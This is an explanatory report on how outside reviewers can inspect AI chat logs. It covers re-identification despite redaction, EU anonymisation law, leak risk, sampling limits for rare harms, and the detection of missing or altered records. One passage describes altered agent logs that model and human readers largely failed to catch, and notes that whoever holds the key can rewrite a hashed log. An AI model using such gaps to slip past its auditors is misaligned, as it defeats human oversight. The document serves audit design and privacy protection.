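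Wen and Li measured how much automatic redaction helps prevent re-identification. They had a model write 822 interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit, so they knew who each one described. The best attackers identified about 48 per cent of these people. Wen and Li then tried several ways of protecting 143 interviews whose subjects at least one attacker had identified.

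| Protection | Text changed | Average success of 12 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Software masks names, places and similar details | 0.42% | 62% |
| The same, then a model rewords the text | 1.50% | 46% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks picks phrases to remove | 2.64% | 35% |
| A model replaces true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34% |

After Presidio, a widely used masking tool from Microsoft, had processed the interviews, at least one attacker could still identify the person in 85.3 per cent of them. The figure would be much lower for ordinary chatbot users, because everyone in the test had a public presence online and the team had picked interviews in which the person could already be identified.

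The team had removed all personal names before the test, so the attackers mostly relied on ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job together with a project and its dates. The 85.3 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many names Presidio missed, and masking can fail even if the software finds every name.

Names that redaction misses are also a problem, especially in a large log. OpenAI's tool made more than 19 billion redactions in the chats it gave the news publishers. If it had missed one identifying detail for every thousand it masked, about 19 million would have remained.

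Adding false details gave the best protection of the methods in the table, but it would make a transcript useless as evidence. It also wasn't completely reliable, since some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

Cutting off the internet also gives only partial protection. Without searching the web, three models that anyone can download identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the people in the full set of interviews. A reviewer with such a model on an isolated machine might still identify people who are well known online.

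### Names in a training corpus

The main danger to people named in training corpora, such as Morag in the invented travel blog, is that someone can search for them and collect the information about them.

Images in CommonPool can be years old. Hong and colleagues explain that its curators took image addresses and captions from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. Someone who put a résumé online in 2014 may have forgotten about it. If she deletes it, people who download the collection later will still get the caption but not the image, though earlier users may have kept the image.

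Letting a few reviewers read a copy of a page that is still online adds very little risk. The risk is greater if the owner has deleted the page, or if the company obtained the text privately, because the reviewers may see something that the public can't. A corpus that includes users' chats also has all the problems of a usage log.

### When data counts as anonymous

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that can show its logs are anonymous can share them much more freely.

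The leading case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the EU's highest court. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors for comments. Datenschutz-notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with codes that only it could trace back. The SRB then passed comments to a third party. The EU's data protection supervisor said that the SRB should have informed people about who would receive their data.

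According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court ruled on 4 September 2025 that the comments, as expressions of personal opinion, related to the people who wrote them. It also held that the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on the SRB's own position when it collected the data. But it accepted that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone.

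An AI company therefore can't avoid telling users about outside reviewers just by arguing that the reviewers won't know who the users are. The GDPR might not apply to the reviewers, but only if the chats contain no clues they could realistically use to identify users.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents Europe's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidance on how to apply the test. It was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the chance of identifying someone does not have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. Data is safely anonymous if it meets three conditions:

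- It contains no combination of details unique to one person.
- Nobody can link a person's record to information about them elsewhere.
- Nobody can use it to work out something meaningful about a particular person that they could not have learned from general knowledge.

Data that fails one of these tests might still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further. The island teacher's chats would fail the first two, since her combination of details is unique and the school's website probably names her. If a company handles all its chats as one data set, one identifiable person brings the whole set under the GDPR. A log of 20 million chats will almost certainly contain at least one such person.

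The EDPB gives contracts less weight than laws, because the parties can change a contract or ignore it. A non-disclosure agreement can support technical controls but can't replace them. A criminal law against identifying people would count for more, unless there was evidence that people were breaking it. A court's protective order would probably count for more than a non-disclosure agreement but less than a criminal law.

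The EDPB also warns companies not to assume that nobody will bother to identify people, since identification can happen by accident. It expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper.

The "motivated intruder" test from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office assumes a competent outsider who wants to identify someone but has no inside knowledge and will not hack into computers or break into buildings. Anthropic modelled its attacker on this intruder. The test is a useful minimum, but it can miss the risk from the teacher's neighbours, who already know about the twins and the ferry. The EDPB's list of possible attackers includes neighbours, rogue employees and cybercriminals.

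AI has also changed what a reasonably competent person can do. Li got similar results by typing requests into ordinary chatbots, without writing any code. Data that would have passed a motivated intruder test in 2020 might therefore fail one now.

### A public file or a locked room?

Anyone could get the AOL, Netflix and Anthropic data, work on it for as long as they liked and compare it with anything on the web. A lawyer in OpenAI's inspection room had no internet connection and could not copy the data, and breaking the rules could have damaged her career. The success rates in these studies therefore greatly overstate the risk from reviewers like her. They are a better guide to what could happen if someone leaked the data or a reviewer published long quotations from it.

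The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the data in a given year. A group of ten would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak that year. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed its platform, and a group of that size would have about a 94 per cent chance.

People at Chinese hospitals used colleagues' accounts to take UK Biobank data, and an IRS contractor stole tax returns that still had names on them. These are the most serious known leaks from the restricted systems in the table, and neither involved clever matching. Limits on copying and on how much each person can open would probably have done more to prevent them than better masking.

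On this evidence, OpenSAFELY protects people best among the systems already in use, and publishing whole conversations protects them worst. The evidence that the locked rooms protect people is mostly that nobody has reported a leak. This is weak evidence, because the people responsible might not find out about one.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Who could misuse it | Evidence of safety |
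|---|---|---|---|
| Public files from AOL and Anthropic | Text with some details removed | Anyone, indefinitely | Poor: outsiders have identified people |
| UK Biobank before April 2026 | Individual records without names | Thousands of researchers, and anyone with a leaked copy | Poor: data appeared on GitHub and on a shopping site |
| Locked room for training data | Unmasked text | A few lawyers and experts | Signed promises and a ban on copying |
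| ChatGPT logs in the Times case | Heavily masked chats | A few lawyers and experts | Court order and copying controls; the publishers say nobody has caused concern |
| METR's visit to OpenAI | Transcripts of AI agents | Three researchers | The agents were taking a test, so few private details were at stake |
| Sworn researchers at the IRS | An extract of individual tax records | Approved economists and IRS staff | Criminal penalties, though these did not stop the contractor |
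| Anthropic Insights | Counts and descriptions of groups | Anyone reading the published results, or someone who plants chats | Imperial's testers identified no users; planted chats exposed illnesses in tests on copies |
| ChatGPT clean room | Results for groups of at least 100 | Staff of the vendor that holds the joined data | Pre-approved queries and published rules |
| OpenSAFELY | Checked tables and graphs | A researcher who writes code to target one person | Public logs, and two people check every file |
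| Planned tax server | Totals with added noise | Someone who combines many answers | A mathematical limit, which is weak if ε is large |

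## What a restricted inspection can miss

OpenSAFELY protects patients partly by showing researchers very little of their data, but similarly limited access can cause a reviewer to miss problems. Some will be missing from the sample by chance, and the size of this error is easy to calculate. Errors from records that the reviewer never received or that software misread are much harder to measure.

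### How rare is too rare for a sample?

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous dosage advice in a fraction p of its conversations, and a reviewer reads n conversations drawn at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − p of being harmless, so the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one bad case is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Conversations read | If it happens once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 | Once in a million |
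|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 250,000 | Almost 100% | 92% | 22% |
| 20 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Each of Anthropic's outside studies covered about 250,000 conversations, so an event that occurs once in a million conversations would probably not have appeared in any given study. It would almost certainly appear in a sample as large as the one in the New York Times case.

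A reviewer who finds no bad cases in a random sample of n conversations can still estimate an upper limit on how common they are. The true rate is probably below 3/n, because at that rate a sample of that size would contain no bad cases only about 5 per cent of the time. For a sample of 250,000 conversations, the limit is 12 per million. A service with a billion conversations a month could therefore have 12,000 bad cases a month without any appearing in the sample.

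Rates estimated from small counts are also uncertain. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in a sample of 20 million chats, or 1.2 per million. The 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. At those rates, ten billion chats would contain between about 8,000 and 18,000 copies.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 conversations and found that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002 per cent. That is at most about five conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be a third of the published figure or more than double it.

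These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for conversations that had no chance of being in the sample. For example, if the chats that OpenAI replaced in the Times sample contained copies at ten times the usual rate, the true rate would be a little over 2 per million, which is outside the interval. A bigger sample with the same fault would give a narrower interval around the same wrong estimate.

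### Who picked the records

In most of the cases so far, the data holder either picked the records or wrote the list from which the reviewer picked.

| Arrangement | Who picked the records | Known gaps | How a reviewer could notice more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data in the locked room | OpenAI | Deleted data sets and earlier versions | Download records and staff testimony |
| ChatGPT logs in the Times case | The publishers, from OpenAI's list | Business and API use, deleted chats, masked text | Comparing the chats they picked with the chats they received |
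| Anthropic's outside studies | Anthropic, at random | Employers' accounts, small groups | Only through what Anthropic discloses |
| METR's visit to OpenAI | OpenAI, mostly by searching for signs of the intrusion | Events outside the agreed dates | Matching agents' messages to transcripts |
| OpenSAFELY | Nobody, because programs run on all available patients | Patients who opted out, and Optum's records in early 2026 | Public documentation |
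| Sworn researchers at the IRS | An IRS employee | Records outside the agreed project | Reading the individual records |

The publishers and METR's researchers were best placed to spot gaps because they had something to compare with the records they received. Researchers who used Facebook data had nothing to compare it with for about two years.

Facebook gave a research consortium, Social Science One, a huge data set on how people viewed, clicked and shared web links. In September 2021 it admitted that the data left out US users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its users in the country. By then at least 110 researchers had received the data, according to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto of the University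 of Urbino, who noticed that the data did not match Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed content.

The error changed some results but not others. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their study with corrected data. Their estimate of the share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10 to 7 per cent. The missing data had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests that the omission was an accident. Reviewers need a way to check for missing records even when they trust the company.

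AI companies' logs are harder to check in this way. Donated chat histories and surveys of workers provide some independent evidence about usage, but neither could show that a company had left half its users out of a sample. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel slightly overstates the problem by saying of the companies' usage reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

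### Independence by permission

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, also worked with outside academics on studies of the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer for about three years. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and interviewed 41 people.

Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it was "independence by permission" and should not be a model for others. He explained why in an interview (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say on methods and interpretation, but they could not themselves analyse the raw data about individual users, and Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds.

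They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably would not volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom and did not get it. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

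Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, which was an innocent reason to start with them. Still, many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation.

Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". That is a mostly fair description of how they wrote their papers, but it leaves out Meta's control over the evidence. This control matters more here than in many industries because, as *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* points out, academics who study drugs or tobacco can often produce their own data, but only the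 platforms hold records of what happens on them.

Anthropic's outside partners were in much the same position, since they could ask only about data that they knew Anthropic had.

### Missing products and missing entries

A complete set of records from one product can still give a misleading picture of a company. Shao and colleagues found that Claude did all or nearly all of the work in 18 per cent of conversations. But their sample excluded Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which are designed to carry out whole tasks, so the share across all of Anthropic's products could be much higher.

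Companies usually disclose gaps like these, but a gap inside a record is harder to notice. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the records that software writes when it runs AI agents. One widely used program, SWE-agent, accepts only one action at a time. When a model's reply contained three, the program rejected it and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs in one test. Each record looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate copy of the messages.

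Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them, and careful reading did not help much.

| Reader | Altered records it flagged | Unaltered records it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes, but it also wrongly flagged two in five of the genuine records. METR's researchers relied on a model to read most of OpenAI's transcripts. These results suggest that neither the model nor the researchers would have reliably noticed a small omission by reading alone.

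Masking can also remove evidence from a record, as the publishers complained when OpenAI hid their names in the chats.

### When the labels disagree with the workers

Even a study that covers all the records can go wrong when software sorts them. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from three companies' chat logs with what American workers said about themselves. David Deming, one of its four authors, also worked on OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users.

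Researchers surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker gave their occupation and saw its ten most important tasks, according to O*NET. They then ticked the tasks that were part of their job and the ones they regularly used AI for. The researchers grouped the tasks into 332 categories and calculated each category's share of all AI use.

The next table shows the category that came top in each source.

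| Task | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written materials | 0.1% | **15.1%** | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | **16.7%** | 0.1% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | **23.2%** |
| Directing an organisation's operations | **4.1%** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The survey's correlation with the logs was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Correlations between the logs themselves were also low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

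Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because the software that labels chats seldom has information about the user's job. When a lawyer asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract, the software may label the task as editing, though under O*NET it would count as drafting a legal document. Only 2.4 per cent of American workers have jobs for which O*NET lists editing as a separate task, so editing as O*NET defines it can't really account for 15 per cent of AI use at work.

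The correlations overstate the disagreement. In each comparison with the survey, a single category accounts for at least half of the total squared difference. When the team compared only the order of the categories, the correlations with the survey rose to between 0.35 and 0.57. Combining the 332 categories into 37 also raised the correlations for ChatGPT and Claude to 0.54.

The survey isn't a perfect standard either. Workers may misremember, and it asks about only ten tasks per job. The logs come from different dates and kinds of user, and OpenAI labels single messages while the other two companies label whole conversations. The labels may also correctly describe what people asked the chatbot to do, but still be misleading when researchers use them to work out which occupations rely on AI, as several studies have done.

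Logs contain nothing about people who don't use AI. The number of chats about a task depends on how many people do that task, how many of them use AI for it, and how many chats each user needs. A reviewer with a perfect log would still need a survey to separate these factors.

Software with access to the user's occupation would probably label chats better. But it would need the text of the chats and the employment records in one place, and combining them would make the data more dangerous.

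### Harms below the minimum

Minimum group sizes can hide events that are common enough to show up clearly in a sample. If Anthropic's system dropped every group with fewer than 1,000 conversations, a study of 250,000 would leave out any group that made up less than 0.4 per cent of the total. If 0.3 per cent of conversations contained dangerous dosage advice, the sample would include about 750 of them, but researchers would see none. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a month would have three million conversations with such advice.

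The actual minimum group size in the Stanford study seems to have been below 1,000 conversations. The 19,447 conversations with high-stakes tasks formed 61 groups, averaging about 319 each, and a minimum of 1,000 would have allowed at most 19 groups. But Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. Other companies also set limits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, reported on Bing Copilot only in totals covering more than 200 users.

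An inspection can also miss conversations because of how the software groups them. The software might split 1,500 similar conversations into two groups of 750 and drop both. Or it might put them in a group with 9,000 ordinary questions about medicines, under a description that doesn't mention any danger.

Leaving out items below a minimum can exaggerate a harm as well as hide it. Facebook's data on web links included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times. People who saw fake news were more likely to share it publicly than people who saw other links, so fake news reached the minimum more often. Using a representative sample without the minimum, Allen, Mobius and colleagues estimated that fake news made up 2.5 per cent of clicks in December 2018, compared with 7 per cent in the corrected Facebook data. Researchers had always known about the minimum, but it distorted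 this figure more than the accidental loss of half the users did.

The simplest remedy is a bigger sample. With 20 million conversations, a minimum of 1,000 would hide only what made up less than 0.005 per cent of the sample. At Anthropic's 2024 prices, asking one question about that many conversations would cost about $10,000. The disadvantage is that more people's chats would go through the system.

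### Samples and counts that the company can't adjust

A reviewer can prevent the company from choosing convenient records by drawing the sample herself. The company first gives her a numbered list of every conversation in the period, showing only the date and product for each. She then picks numbers at random, and the company hands over those conversations. The list has to come first because a company that knew her numbers in advance could assign those numbers to harmless conversations. If a conversation she picked is missing, the company has to explain why.

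An inspector can't pick a conversation that was never on the list. To guard against later changes to the list, the company could hash every conversation each night, combine the hashes into one short code, and give that code and the number of conversations to someone outside the company. If anyone later removed or edited a conversation, the conversations would no longer match the code.

This works well against tampering after the fact. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of a log in which each entry carried a code that depended on the entry before it. The test detected all 500 tampering attempts, which included deleting, editing and reordering entries. The codes also depended on a secret key, so a company that held the key could rewrite the whole log and recalculate them. An outsider should therefore hold a copy of the nightly code.

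The company could still delete chats when users asked. It would keep the hash and mark the chat as deleted, so a reviewer could see how many chats were deleted and when. In the Times case, such a record would have shown how many chats OpenAI deleted after the May 2025 order, but not what was in them.

Hashes can't show that a record was true or complete when it was written. Dai and colleagues made a program write false records as it ran. It left out a reply in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in another 14, and the hashes matched in all 28.

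*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why an auditor can use an incomplete log to disprove a claim but not to confirm it. Suppose a firm says a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. One genuine email without an approval proves the claim false, even if half the log is missing, as long as the list of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs to know she has seen every email. She could find out by comparing the agent's log with the mail server's, because every outgoing email has to pass through the server.

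Comparing a log with a separate record detects alterations much better than careful reading does. When Dai and colleagues compared agents' records with a separate log of the messages to and from the model, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. For a chatbot, a reviewer could compare the number of conversations in the log with network traffic or customers' bills. The AI company also writes most of those records, but altering several of them consistently would be harder than altering one.

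### Planted records and second searches

Adding test records to a sample can show how much a search misses. For example, before the company masks the sample, an independent person could add 200 invented chats that contain known passages from news articles. If the expert's search finds 150 of them, it catches about 75 per cent. The 24 copies found in the Times sample would then suggest that it contains about 32, or 1.6 per million chats.

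The reviewer could also hold the test conversations on ordinary accounts to check whether the company stores them at all. But OpenAI's sample contained no more than one conversation in 500, so it would probably include none of 200 test conversations. This version of the test makes sense only if the search covers the whole log.

Test records have to resemble real ones, and the company must not know which they are. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that, in a fairness audit, a company that knows what the auditor expects a good model to look like can always choose a model that appears both fair and honest. Similarly, a company that recognised the test records could preserve only those.

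Another check is to have a different team repeat the analysis, which can catch programming mistakes and bad labels but can't reveal records that are missing from everyone's copy of the data. All 110 researchers with Facebook's data could have repeated each other's work and got the same wrong answers.

A repeat search is more useful if the second team uses its own method. Suppose the first team finds 300 cases of dangerous advice and the second finds 200, with 150 found by both. The second team has then found half of the first team's cases. If it also found half of all cases, the total is about 400, and the two teams together missed about 50. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same kind of case, such as advice that uses a drug's nickname.

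Auditors without access to a model will find it harder to repeat a test on it. Some could train a copy instead, but *Access Denied* (2025) concludes that this is very likely to mislead them unless they have good data and accurate details of how the original was built.

### Counting first, then reading

Reviewers can also combine summary results with a small amount of reading. A program searches the whole log and returns only counts. A few sworn reviewers, subject to penalties like those for researchers at the IRS, then read the conversations it flagged and check whether each was flagged correctly.

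The program might flag 2,000 conversations in a log of 20 million, and the reviewers might judge that 300 of those contain dangerous advice. They then know that these 300 cases are real, and almost all of the users' chats have stayed private. If the program had returned only a count, the public would have heard of 2,000 cases.

To find out what the program missed, the reviewers also read 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from among the others and find no cases. By the 3/n rule, the rate among all the other conversations is probably below 0.06 per cent. But 0.06 per cent of 20 million is 12,000, so the program could have missed 40 times as many cases as it found. To lower that limit from 12,000 to 300, the reviewers would have to read 200,000 conversations and still find no cases.

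A less strict program would usually be better. If it flagged 20,000 conversations instead of 2,000, the reviewers would have ten times as much to read but a much better chance of finding the cases with unusual wording. They could test each version on planted chats before anyone opened a real one.
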